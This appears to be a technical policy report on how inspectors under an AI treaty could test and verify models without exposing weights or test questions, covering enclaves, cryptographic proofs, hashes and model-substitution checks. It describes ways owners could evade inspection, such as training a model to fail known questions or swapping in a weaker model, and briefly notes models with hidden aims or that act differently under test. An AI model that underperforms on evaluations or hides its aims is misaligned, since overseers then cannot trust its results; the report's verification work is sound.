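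A request for access must state its purpose, its legal basis and a deadline. A company that does not provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which is more protection than the MIRI draft gives an owner.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and has sent its first binding requests for information. Such a request usually comes before an evaluation. It obliges a company to supply documents, and the Commission can fine the company for incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents don't settle the question, the Commission can ask for the model itself.

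The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, and most of them must appoint a representative there. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But its power depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. A developer in Hangzhou with no European customers or assets could ignore a fine. The Act is also poorly suited to examining a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory outside Europe, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. A rival state would worry most about these two kinds of models.

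### American law

American states have so far relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not give officials the right to test models. SB 315 in Illinois adds audits from 2028. How much the auditors learn will depend on whether they examine the models or mainly check that a company has followed its own procedures.

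State and federal authorities can also use ordinary legal powers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into the AI industry and can compel companies to answer questions. Authorities may learn more about a past incident this way than from a voluntary assessment, but the process is slow and was not designed for testing a new model.

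All of these laws apply to a foreign company only through its business in the United States. Illinois can penalise a Chinese developer with customers in Chicago, but it cannot send an auditor into a Chinese data centre, and the developer could avoid the law by leaving the state's market.

### Why rivals could not simply copy these arrangements

A company that gives METR or the British institute access takes a fairly small risk, because it could end the arrangement and probably sue if an evaluator leaked a secret. A Chinese official who took a secret home from an American company would be beyond the reach of American courts, and the official's government might welcome the information.

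In the November assessment of Anthropic, METR saw the sensitive evidence, and Anthropic removed it only from the published version. If Chinese inspectors had carried out the assessment instead, McCandlish's concern about helping other developers go faster would have been much stronger, and the company would probably have hidden the evidence from them as well. The inspectors could then have reported only that they had been unable to check the most important facts. Sending METR in their place would not satisfy Beijing, because it would have to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company.

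A military laboratory would also have different incentives to consent, because it has no customers to reassure. OpenAI and Anthropic invited evaluators while under public pressure over their models' behaviour, and they want customers and governments to trust them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but a government can describe an incident in its own words without letting anyone examine the model.

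Some of the working rules might still suit a treaty. Inspectors could use the owner's hardware on the owner's premises, publish a list of the requests the owner refused, and say which conclusions rested on hidden evidence. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce also depends on a committee that both sides allow to read the full report. The technical body could serve as that committee between rival states only if Article X of the MIRI draft no longer required it to pass everything to the US and Chinese governments.

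## Testing a model without handing it over

An evaluator who queries a model through the company's interface never gets the weights, but the company's servers receive every question in readable form. Rival states would need an arrangement that kept the weights from the inspectors and the questions from the owner.

### Why inspectors keep their questions secret

A test loses much of its value once developers have trained a model on the questions. This often happens by accident, because training data from the internet can include published tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found such leaks raise scores, especially in larger models.

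Under a treaty, the owner would usually want the model to get a low score. If the owner knew in advance which 500 questions inspectors would ask about making pathogens, it could train the model to fail them while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. Some questions would also reveal sensitive information, such as the existence of a flaw in a country's power grid. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes secrecy as particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

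Companies can promise by contract not to store an evaluator's questions or train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods did too little to protect both sides' secrets, especially the evaluators'. A third party could hold the secrets instead. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests companies' models on datasets supplied by others and keeps the data out of training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

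The technical body in the MIRI draft would have a similar role, but it would hold the model as well as the test questions. Article X would presumably require it to share the tests it writes with the United States and China, so an American company might get the questions from its own government before the inspectors arrived.

### Supervised tests at the owner's site

In the simplest arrangement, the owner loads the model onto its own machines and disconnects them from outside networks. The inspectors bring their questions and test software, run the tests while the owner's staff watch, and leave with the results both sides agreed to release. The weights stay on the owner's machines, and nobody needs new technology. METR's team at Anthropic already works on company hardware, though with far more goodwill than rival states would have.

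The main weakness is that the owner controls the computers. Even if the inspectors guard the drive that holds their questions, the questions must reach the owner's chips, where the owner can record them. The owner could also load a different model from the one it declared, so inspectors need to check the model's identity separately.

Inspectors could assume that the owner has kept every question, and use each one only once. If a technical body tested 50 models a year with 1,000 questions each, it would need 50,000 new questions every year. Each set would also have to be as hard as the last, or the scores would not be comparable.

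### A cluster that both sides guard

The test could take place in a small cluster that both sides had inspected, so that neither would have to rely on the other's computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such "trusted clusters" among the things engineers still have to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing facilities that every party trusts "a tall order". Both works discuss them mainly as a way to check how a state has used its chips, but the same machines could test a finished model.

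Britain and Norway tried something similar for nuclear warheads. From 2007 they jointly designed a detector that measured the radiation from a closed container and showed only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents fitted an agreed description. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, could check an object without learning how a warhead is built. The exercises used harmless stand-ins for warheads. The detector's electronics were simple enough for both countries to understand, but an H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors, so nobody could vet one as thoroughly.

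Random selection could make up for some of this. Suppose the two sides buy 32 H100s, pick 16 at random to take apart, and use the rest. The dismantled chips would cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, and the other 16 would have enough memory for a trillion weights at one byte each. If someone had tampered with four of the 32 chips, the chance that all four escaped dismantling would be

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 5%.

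A single altered chip would escape half the time, however, and the method assumes that experts would recognise tampering when they saw it.

For the test, the owner's staff would bring the weights on an encrypted drive, and the inspectors would bring their questions and software. The room would have no outside connection, and its door would need a key from each side. The machines would run the test and print the agreed results. Both sides would then watch staff cut the power and destroy every drive, so that neither side left with a device containing the other's secrets.

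A hidden transmitter could still defeat this, for example by sending signals through the power supply. At 1,000 bits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but the inspectors' 10,000 questions, at 200 characters each, would take less than four and a half hours. A slow leak is therefore usually a greater risk to the inspectors than to the owner. However, the key to the encrypted drive might be only 256 bits long and could leak quickly, so the owner must make sure that nobody has copied the drive.

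### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of the software running in the enclave. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so anyone can check that the chip is genuine.

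A test in an enclave has five steps:

1. The owner and the inspector agree on the software, and each reads the code or has someone it trusts read it.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects.
4. If the fingerprints match, the owner sends in the weights and the inspector sends in the questions, both encrypted.
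5. Once both sides have approved the run, the software carries out the test, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

The fingerprint is useful only if both sides know which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file. They make an exception for the chip's lowest-level software, which manufacturers keep secret.

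An agreed score can reveal very little about the weights. A whole-number score from 0 to 10,000 carries at most about 13.3 bits of information (log₂ 10,001), so a dishonest inspector would need more than a trillion tests to smuggle out a two-terabyte model through the scores. The model's full answers carry far more information, and a rival could use them to train its own model by distillation.

But a bare score also hides near misses and grading mistakes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system both sides trust to be impartial could conduct the evaluation, reading everything but reporting only a conclusion.

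Each side may also want to hide some of its code. The owner's software for running the model can reveal the model's architecture, and the inspector may want to keep its grading method secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting both sides black out parts of their code. A program would then check that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

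Enclaves could also let auditors examine a model more closely. Tinfoil (2026), which provides a platform for enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which auditors could record and alter a model's internal activity during a run. Controls on outgoing data would limit what auditors could take away.

### What the enclave trials have shown

The cheapest enclaves are very slow. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They had to compress the model to four bits per weight and run it on ordinary processors, because this kind of enclave could not use a graphics chip (GPU). The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU outside an enclave.

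At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and just over 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave run costs $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of the GPU run. (Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, which is the result if the enclave run is priced at the rate for ordinary processors without an enclave.) The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, down from 58.9% for the original. An owner that wanted to look harmless might welcome such a loss, so inspectors should have a say in any compression.

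Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this on an Nvidia H100 by the nonprofit OpenMined, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the code, even though they were all on the same call. The trial did not hide the model's architecture.

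In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI's questions came from the industry group MLCommons, covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had never been used on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

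AVERI's staff graded the model's answers themselves, so more than a score left the enclave. Trask and colleagues do not report how long the test took or what it cost. Their estimate that an enclave slows computation by less than 5% comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing, which fits the 2024 result. NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations, which may produce more independent figures.

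AVERI still had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary functions that AVERI could not inspect, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. Google also owned the cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement. Chinese inspectors would probably refuse, because the hidden code might copy their questions and they would have only the tested company's assurance that it did not.

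### Whom an enclave asks states to trust

An enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer does not help anyone break it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese inspector would have to believe that the US government had not obtained the companies' secret keys. A well-resourced state may also be able to break into current chips without the manufacturer's help.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on different manufacturers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the result it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also makes secrets easier to steal, because each manufacturer's hardware would hold both sides' secrets. If, for illustration, an American chip and a Chinese chip each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised, so that neither result is reliable, is only 0.25%. But the chance that at least one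 leaks secrets is almost 10%.

Model size is another limit. The 2026 trial needed only one H100 GPU, but a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13, even at one byte per weight. Trask and colleagues name clusters of linked enclaves as their next step. In a cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal how the owner built the model, even if the messages were encrypted.

The 2026 trial used an ordinary H100. More secure hardware is possible, but the published timelines are rough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one type of add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device would be a secure processor that monitors the AI chip, perhaps in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Verifying International Agreements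 on AI* recommends building openly published, closely vetted security features into the AI chips themselves, and warns that states may have to replace chips that are not secure.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, an inspector can check a model's answers mathematically instead of trusting a chip. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The inspector then sends a question, and the owner runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. The inspector can check this proof without seeing the weights.

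The check takes much less work than running the model again. A model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, calculating C = AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. An inspector who receives C from the owner can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes 3n² multiplications, so for n = 5,000 the inspector does 75 million instead of 125 billion. If the owner could not predict r, a wrong C will almost never pass. Proof systems for AI models apply related checks to every step of the calculation. They use the commitment so that the inspector does not need the matrices, and add random numbers to hide the weights.

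These proofs used to take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, taking 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The same paper offers a check that takes milliseconds, but its proof contains some of the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models.

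By November the cost had fallen sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) produced a proof of a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof cost 6.4 cents at public prices and took 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, depending on the test. A false proof would have about one chance in 10³¹ of passing on each attempt.

But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little information about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, so an owner that answered two evaluations of 10,000 questions each would in effect have handed over its model.

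Solberg also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. Anthropic used it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with about 400 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. On one H100, FlashProve handled about 111 tokens per second in blocks of 1,024. At that speed, 10,000 blocks would take about 26 hours and cost $77, assuming rent of $3 per chip-hour. By default, each proof confirms only the token that follows the block. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard.

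The computation these proofs require is therefore no longer the main objection to them, at least for models of this size. Hiding the architecture is harder, because the inspector has to know which calculation the proof covers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims to prove answers from commercial models while hiding their weights, but it leaves the rough dimensions of some models visible and postpones full concealment of the architecture. *NanoZK* (2026) makes every proof for part of a layer about the same size, so that proof length does not reveal the model's width. Its experiments went up to a width of 768, whereas Qwen2.5-32B has a width of 5,120.

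Sable and FlashProve also prove answers from a version of the model converted to use only whole numbers, because a GPU's usual arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An owner who keeps the weights secret could deliberately convert the model badly and then give valid proofs of the weakened model's answers. Song claims to avoid the conversion.

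Zero-knowledge proofs do not keep the inspectors' questions secret, because the owner has to run the model on them. If the owner has to publish the commitment to its model before the questions arrive, it cannot train that model on them. But it can train its next model on them, so the inspectors would still need new questions each time.

### Multiparty computation

Multiparty computation can hide both the weights and the questions without a trusted chip. Each side splits its numbers into random-looking shares and distributes them among two or more computers. The computers exchange messages and work out shares of the answer, but none holds a complete weight or question.

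Suppose they need to multiply a secret weight w = 7 by a secret input x = 5, and they keep only the last two digits of every number. Before the test, each computer receives shares of two random numbers, a = 52 and b = 91, and of c = 32, the last two digits of a × b. The computers then reveal w − a, which is 55 when they keep two digits, and x − b, which is 14. These values disclose nothing about w or x, because nobody knows a or b. But the computers can combine them with their shares to calculate

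wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b) = 32 + 5,005 + 728 + 770 = 6,535.

The last two digits are 35, which is 7 × 5.

A large model needs billions of such multiplications for every token, along with other operations that are harder to split, so the computers must exchange enormous amounts of data. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Later systems are faster but still much slower than running the model in an enclave on a GPU.

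The method fails if the computers' operators pool their shares. The owner and the inspector could each run one computer, since neither wants to reveal its secret. One of them might still feed in false numbers to change the result, and guarding against that takes more computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* shows that a method for keeping a user's question private can also provide some evidence that the answer came from the right model, with little extra computation.

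### Choosing between the arrangements

| Arrangement | What stays secret | Cost | Readiness | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test at the owner's site | Weights, but not questions | Mainly staff and new questions | In use by private evaluators | The owner, who controls the computers |
| Jointly guarded cluster | Weights and questions | About $1 million for 32 chips, plus guards | Not yet built | One's own guards and chip experts |
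| Trusted execution environment | Weights and questions, if no hidden code can send data out | Under 5% extra computing on a GPU, by Nvidia's figure, plus time for approvals | Tried with one small commercial model | The chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the attestation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, but not questions or the rough architecture | Tens of times the cost of running the model, judging by Sable | Prototypes on open models | The proof's mathematics and software |
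| Multiparty computation | Weights and questions, but not the architecture | The highest of the five | Research systems | The computers' operators, who must not pool their shares |

A treaty that took effect soon would have to start with supervised tests and single-use questions. The best next step would be to put enclaves inside a jointly guarded cluster. Guards from both sides would stop a state from taking a chip to a laboratory to attack it, and the enclaves' encryption would limit what a dishonest guard could steal. The MIRI draft already has the technical body run its tests at its own facilities or in monitored data centres, so the draft would need an annex on the equipment but no new rule on access.

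## Checking that the tested model is the model in use

An owner who wants a model to look harmless can submit a weaker one for testing, such as a checkpoint from halfway through training, and use the finished model after the inspectors have gone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this among the main difficulties in evaluating another country's models. It proposes checking that the weights and code in the test are the same as those in training or deployment.

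Most research on such checks comes from the commercial market, where a company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly running a smaller or compressed one. The same methods might catch a state that breaks a treaty by secretly running a more capable, forbidden model. But a company has to use the smaller model for a large share of its answers to save much, while a state may need the forbidden model for only a few.

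### Fixing the weights with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and always gives the same number for the same file. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a trillion would change a model's hash just as thoroughly. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from the hash to an unknown set of weights. An owner can therefore commit to a model by publishing its hash.

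Inspectors would need to check the commitment three times. When training ends, the owner commits to a hash of the final weights. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can demand the final model, so its staff could calculate the hash themselves. At the evaluation, the machine that loads the model hashes the file again, and the two results must match. Inspectors then repeat the check at unannounced times on the machines that serve the model to users. The owner's computers can't be relied on for these checks, because they could hash one file and run another. So inspectors need either protected hardware or a way to check the model's answers.

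A matching hash also doesn't show where the file came from. An owner could commit to a checkpoint from midway through training and claim that training ended there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes re-running parts of the declared work on trusted clusters. Inspectors could start from one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data for a short stretch, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This would show that the committed model came from the declared run, but the owner might have continued training it in secret. To rule that out, inspectors need an account of what the chips did afterwards.

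Hashes can also link evidence from different places. For example, the paper suggests that an employee privately review the training code the owner has declared. The inspectors would take away only a hash, which they would compare with the code the owner has declared elsewhere.

### Harmless changes that break the match

Owners often run a model in a different form from the one that training produced. To save memory, they may compress it by storing each weight less precisely, so that 0.13719 becomes 0.14. If each weight goes from sixteen bits to four, a two-terabyte file shrinks to half a terabyte. The new file's hash is completely different from the old file's, even if the model's answers hardly change. Saving identical weights in another file format also changes the hash.

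The hash shows inspectors that a model's files have changed, but not whether the change was harmless. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared five open models with versions compressed to eight bits. Llama 3 70B scored about 36% on a set of maths problems in both forms, but the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20% to 15%. Compression changes the hash, and so would further training to restore a dangerous skill.

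The owner could commit to the conversion program as well as to both files. Inspectors would then run the program on the original weights in a jointly guarded cluster and check that the output's hash matched that of the converted file. Simple rounding gives an identical file every time, but more complex compression methods may not. The technical body could keep a register of approved hashes for each model and treat any other version as a new model that needs its own test.

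### Why the same model can give different answers

Inspectors who cannot see which model the owner's machines are running can check the machines' outputs instead. They choose answers at random from the owner's log, run the declared model on the same inputs in a trusted cluster, and compare the results.

Even if an honest owner is running the tested model, its answers may differ from those it gave in the test. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same open models, and never got an exact match.

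Rounding is a major cause. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits of every number can get different results when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds this to 1,001. AI chips keep more digits but do a huge number of additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. The effects often appear only in the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recommends measuring those. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

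Engineers can remove much of this variation by making the chips add in a fixed order. This gives identical results as long as the hardware and software stay the same. *LLM-42* (2026) describes software that generates text quickly, checks it using a consistent order of additions, and goes back when it finds a mismatch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six obstacles to repeating an answer exactly, including differences in chips and software, and says that fairly straightforward methods could remove them all. A treaty could require owners to adopt such methods. Until they do, inspectors need a check that tolerates small differences.

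### Re-running answers with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed a check of this kind. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. In many systems, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The software generates all the random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, so inspectors who know the seed can reproduce them.

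Suppose the declared model gives "blue" a score of 4.9 and "red" a score of 5.0. Adding their random numbers, 0.5 and 0.3, gives totals of 5.4 and 5.3, so the model should choose "blue". If the owner's log contains "red" instead, the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it contains "green", with a total of 1.2, the gap is 4.2, and a different model is a more likely explanation. Inspectors average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average from honest runs. They can run a whole answer through the model at once, which in practice processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it again.

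More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The table shows how well the method detected four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, when honest runs came from a mixture of two types of Nvidia chip. Each figure is the average share of altered batches caught at false-alarm rates between zero and 1%. The percentages are converted from the paper's published scores, assuming these use the standard scaling.

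| Change to the declared set-up | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | Over 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed to four bits | 59% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored calculations about earlier text compressed to eight bits | 8% | 18% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| Slightly more randomness in choosing tokens | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

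The complete failure in the last row matters little for a treaty, since slightly more randomness would hardly make a model more dangerous. The failure also disappeared when both sides used the same chips and software. But the experiments covered only Nvidia chips, and a Chinese owner might use Huawei's. Inspectors would have to measure the differences between honest runs on both makes before setting a threshold for cheating. One honest set-up with different software already produced gaps about as large as those from compressing the stored calculations, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

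The experiments covered compression, wrong settings and software faults. A completely different model should be easier to detect than four-bit compression, because its preferences would differ more from those of the declared model. A version of the declared model with a little extra training could be harder to detect, and using one is also a more plausible way to cheat on a treaty. Tests on such versions would help treaty negotiators more than further tests of compression.

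Comparing the model's internal numbers takes far less text. Karvonen and colleagues could detect four-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens with a second method of this kind. But a match shows only that the declared model has processed the text, not that it wrote it. An owner could write an answer with a secret model, run the declared model over it, and hand over the declared model's internal numbers. A company trying to save on computing would gain nothing by doing this, but a state hiding a stronger model might be willing to do the extra computation. Inspectors under a treaty should therefore insist on the seeds.

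A mismatch does not prove cheating. Karvonen and colleagues checked about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' results were consistent with their advertised set-ups. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference.

Anyone could carry out that audit because the weights are public. For a private model, inspectors would need their own copy or a guarded cluster where the owner had loaded one. They would also need a log that the owner could not alter and samples chosen in a way the owner could not predict. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sets both of these conditions for similar checks.

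### Tests for inspectors who can only send queries

Inspectors without the weights can collect answers during the official evaluation, put the same prompts to the model in use, and test whether one model could have produced both sets of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers by counting the positions at which two of them have the same token. If one model produced both sets, answers from different sets should match at about as many positions as answers from the same set.

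For example, suppose the tested model answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the deployed model answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Treat each word as a token. Within each set, the two answers match at two positions. Across the sets, the four possible pairs match at 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The distance between the sets is

2 + 2 − (2 × 0.5) = 3.

With enough answers from a single model, the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether a distance is suspicious, inspectors can mix all the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a split produces a distance at least as large as the one they measured. If fewer than 5% of the splits do, they conclude that the models differ, though an honest owner would still fail about one test in twenty.

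Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With a 5% false-alarm rate, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models (watermarking alters a model to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text). It also detected additional training more than half the time after as few as 42 training steps. When they compared 13 different models in pairs, the test always told the two apart unless both came from the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

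That weakness matters because an owner might well submit a small model from the same family as the one it deploys. If inspectors repeat the test and the results are independent, both tests miss the switch only about 6% of the time, but the chance that at least one wrongly flags an honest owner rises to almost 10%. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar, so inspectors could afford a larger sample and a stricter threshold.

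Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same method. On smaller models, it usually failed to detect compression to eight bits even when every answer came from the compressed version. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Gao and colleagues' median included heavier compression and watermarks, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result shows how well the test would detect a small share of answers from a much stronger model.

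Other methods that use only text have similar limits. Trained classifiers can distinguish many models by their style, but Cai and colleagues found that the classifiers did no better than guessing when one model was a compressed version of the other. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one. A provider can also recognise standard test questions and send only those to the declared model, so inspectors would do better to send ordinary-looking questions from ordinary accounts.

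More recent work applies these tests to companies that resell access to other firms' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial resellers. In the test, services that one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave different answers from OpenAI's own. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the answers sampled. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of answers comes from a substitute, which would be useful when a provider swaps models only some of the time.

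For a treaty, the comparison would be fair only if the evaluation used the same hidden instructions and filters as the public service. Otherwise an honest owner could fail the check because its chatbot was instructed to give short answers. The method also wouldn't work for a military model that accepts no outside queries.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a share *p* of the logged answers comes from an undeclared model, and inspectors recognise every such answer they examine. One random answer misses the cheating with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* answers are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is

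1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one substitute answer, inspectors need a sample size *n* of at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are substitutes. This is approximately 3/*p*. If 1% of the answers are substitutes, inspectors need 299 samples, and if 0.1% are, they need 2,995.

The size of the log hardly affects these numbers, so 299 samples work as well for a billion answers as for a million. Re-running 2,995 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 1.5 million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at ordinary commercial prices. Most of the money would go to building and guarding the trusted cluster.

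But a tiny share of a large service can still be a lot of answers. If a state hides 1,000 forbidden answers among ten million a day, or 0.01%, a sample of 2,995 answers has only a 26% chance of including one. A state that needed the forbidden model for just one day would therefore probably go undetected. If the cheating continues at the same rate, taking that many samples every day for ten days raises the chance of detection to 95%.

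The figure of 299 samples to detect 1% substitution also assumes, generously, that inspectors recognise every substitute. If they recognise only half, they need 598. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most checks, but many answers have only a few hundred. Pooling answers helps when the owner has altered all of them. If only 1% are substitutes, a batch of 10,000 tokens contains about 100 from them, and averaging could hide those. Karvonen and colleagues had a related problem with a fault that affected 1% of tokens. They detected it reliably in batches of 10,000 tokens by concentrating on the largest gaps instead of the average.

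The chance of a false alarm grows with the sample size, just as the chance of detection does. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a sample of 299 from an honest owner has a 95% chance of producing at least one alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one honest answer in 5,800. Inspectors should therefore use a quick check to select suspicious answers, then re-run those on the same type of chip and software the owner uses before accusing the owner.

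### Copies and tools outside the sample

Inspectors can sample only answers that appear in the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking declared work from finding undeclared work in known data centres and from finding hidden data centres. However many answers inspectors sampled, a state could pass every check on its public chatbot while a stronger model ran on unregistered chips, or on registered chips during hours when the log showed them as idle. Even for a declared model, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring every copy as difficult.

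An owner can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. The owner might connect the model to a program that runs code, or let it try a task many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 5% of attempts and is allowed only one attempt in the evaluation. If the deployed system makes 100 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked, it succeeds 99.4% of the time. The hash would still match, and re-running any answer would confirm that the declared model produced it.

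A commitment can cover the owner's tools as well as the weights, so that adding a tool requires a new test. But customers can build other tools around a model using only its public interface, so the evaluation would have to include the strongest tools that inspectors could find or build.

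## What cannot be verified without running or opening the model

Matching hashes and re-run answers can show that an owner is using the model it declared. Inspectors still have to find out what that model can do, what it could do after a little more training, whether it has undisclosed aims, and whether it behaves differently when tested. Their access determines how many of these questions they can answer.

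### What each degree of access can answer

| Access | Ability shown in a test | Ability after further training | Hidden aims | Different behaviour under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results | Whatever the owner tested and chose to report | Only if the owner tried it | Only if the owner looked for them | Only if the owner looked for it |
| Query access | Yes, but only as a minimum | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
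| Supervised access | Yes, and usually closer to the maximum | Yes | More often, especially with the training data | Better evidence, but no reliable test |
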